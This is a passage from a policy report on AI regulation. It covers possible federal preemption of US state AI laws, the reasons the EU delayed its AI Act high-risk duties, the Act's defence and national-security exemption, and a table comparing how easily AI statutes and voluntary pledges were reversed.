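After the November elections, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats would take the majority in Congress in January. That makes Congress less likely to ban state AI laws outright, but no less likely to replace them with federal ones as part of a bargain. Many Democrats want national safety standards, and many companies would accept some if they no longer had to follow different rules in each state. Such a bargain could even strengthen the safeguards if the federal rules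 were at least as strict as the state ones and were enforced.

### Why the European Union postponed its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, judging who gets credit and operating some medical devices. Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other things. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on one in May 2026. Most of the duties now start in December 2027, and those for regulated products in August 2028.

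Critics of the delay blame pressure from the United States and from industry, and both were substantial. Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the act, and that in February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and other measures in response to foreign rules that harm American technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had made a similar request.

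The Commission said it proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. The act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching legal duty. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but most were still unfinished when it made the proposal. Without them, a hospital supplier would have had to guess what "suitably accurate" meant and risk a fine for guessing wrong.

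If American pressure had been the decisive reason for the delay, the Commission would have had most reason to postpone the act's duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies and which Meta had openly criticised. Those duties took effect on time in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, also on time. The voluntary code of practice for these duties was ready. The EU therefore postponed only the rules that lacked technical guidance, which fits the Commission's explanation better than it fits American pressure.

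Late standards only partly explain the Commission's proposal. It also loosened a duty on companies to train their staff in AI, which did not depend on any standard. A government that wanted the high-risk rules to start on time could have pressed the standards bodies harder or issued temporary guidance. Business complaints probably made a long delay more attractive than these alternatives.

The postponed rules cover serious harms, such as unfair rejection for a job or a loan, but the rules for models that could contribute to a catastrophe were not postponed. This is also evidence against the idea that safeguards fail first where the stakes are highest.

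### Which uses the EU's national-security exemption removes

European governments kept their most sensitive uses of AI out of the EU's AI Act before it became law. The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted AI used only for military purposes, and the member states widened the exemption to cover defence and national security. The final act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for those purposes, whether by a public agency or a private contractor.

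The act therefore does not cover an army's targeting software or a system that an intelligence service uses only to sift through intercepted messages. It still covers police work, with exceptions. For example, it generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but allows it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same system to an army and to a shopping centre, the act still applies to the civilian use. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties under the act, even if a defence ministry is one of the customers.

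The legal reason for the exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Other laws, including human rights law and the law of armed conflict, still restrict what governments may do. But the exemption covers much the same uses that Anthropic refused to allow in its Pentagon contracts. The AI Act would not stop a European defence ministry from using a fully autonomous weapon, or an intelligence service from using AI for mass surveillance. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

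This is the best evidence in European law for the pessimistic view of safeguards. The governments exempted themselves from the rule at the start, when doing so attracted little attention, rather than breaking it later in a crisis.

### Were statutes harder to undo than pledges?

The table compares how the main reversals happened. It includes one attempt that failed.

| Safeguard | What happened | Who had to agree | Time taken |
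|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Trump revoked it | The president | His first day in office |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | The company dropped it | Its leaders and board | About a year of internal argument |
| British institute's early access | Developers withheld models, then could share them again | The White House and the developers | 17 days until access was restored |
| State AI laws | Ten-year ban failed | The House agreed, 215 to 214; the Senate refused, 99 to 1 | Six weeks between the votes |
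| Colorado's AI Act | The state postponed it, then replaced it | The legislature and the governor | Two years after it became law |
| EU high-risk duties | Postponed by 16 months, or 12 for AI in regulated products | The Parliament and the member states | About six months from proposal to agreement |

Statutes were harder to undo than executive actions. An executive could revoke an order, rename an institute or cut off its access without anyone else's approval. No single person could repeal a statute, and anyone who wanted to weaken one had to argue for it in public. The Senate vote is the clearest example, because the president's allies controlled both chambers and still lost by an almost unanimous vote.

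The difference is smaller than it looks, because a legislature can change a law quite quickly once most of its members want to. The European Parliament settled its position on the delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Six months is less time than Anthropic spent arguing over its pause. A statute therefore protects a safeguard mainly against an executive or a company acting alone.

Opponents also had less reason to fight the laws that survived, because those laws largely require what big developers were already doing. A law that ordered a company to stop training a valuable model would attract far more opposition, and nobody has yet tested whether it would last.

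Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules were also alike in that neither had taken effect. Before a law takes effect, companies have not yet paid to comply with it, nobody has grown used to its protection, and legislators can call a retreat a postponement. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, which left opponents little time, while New York's RAISE Act gives them more than a year.
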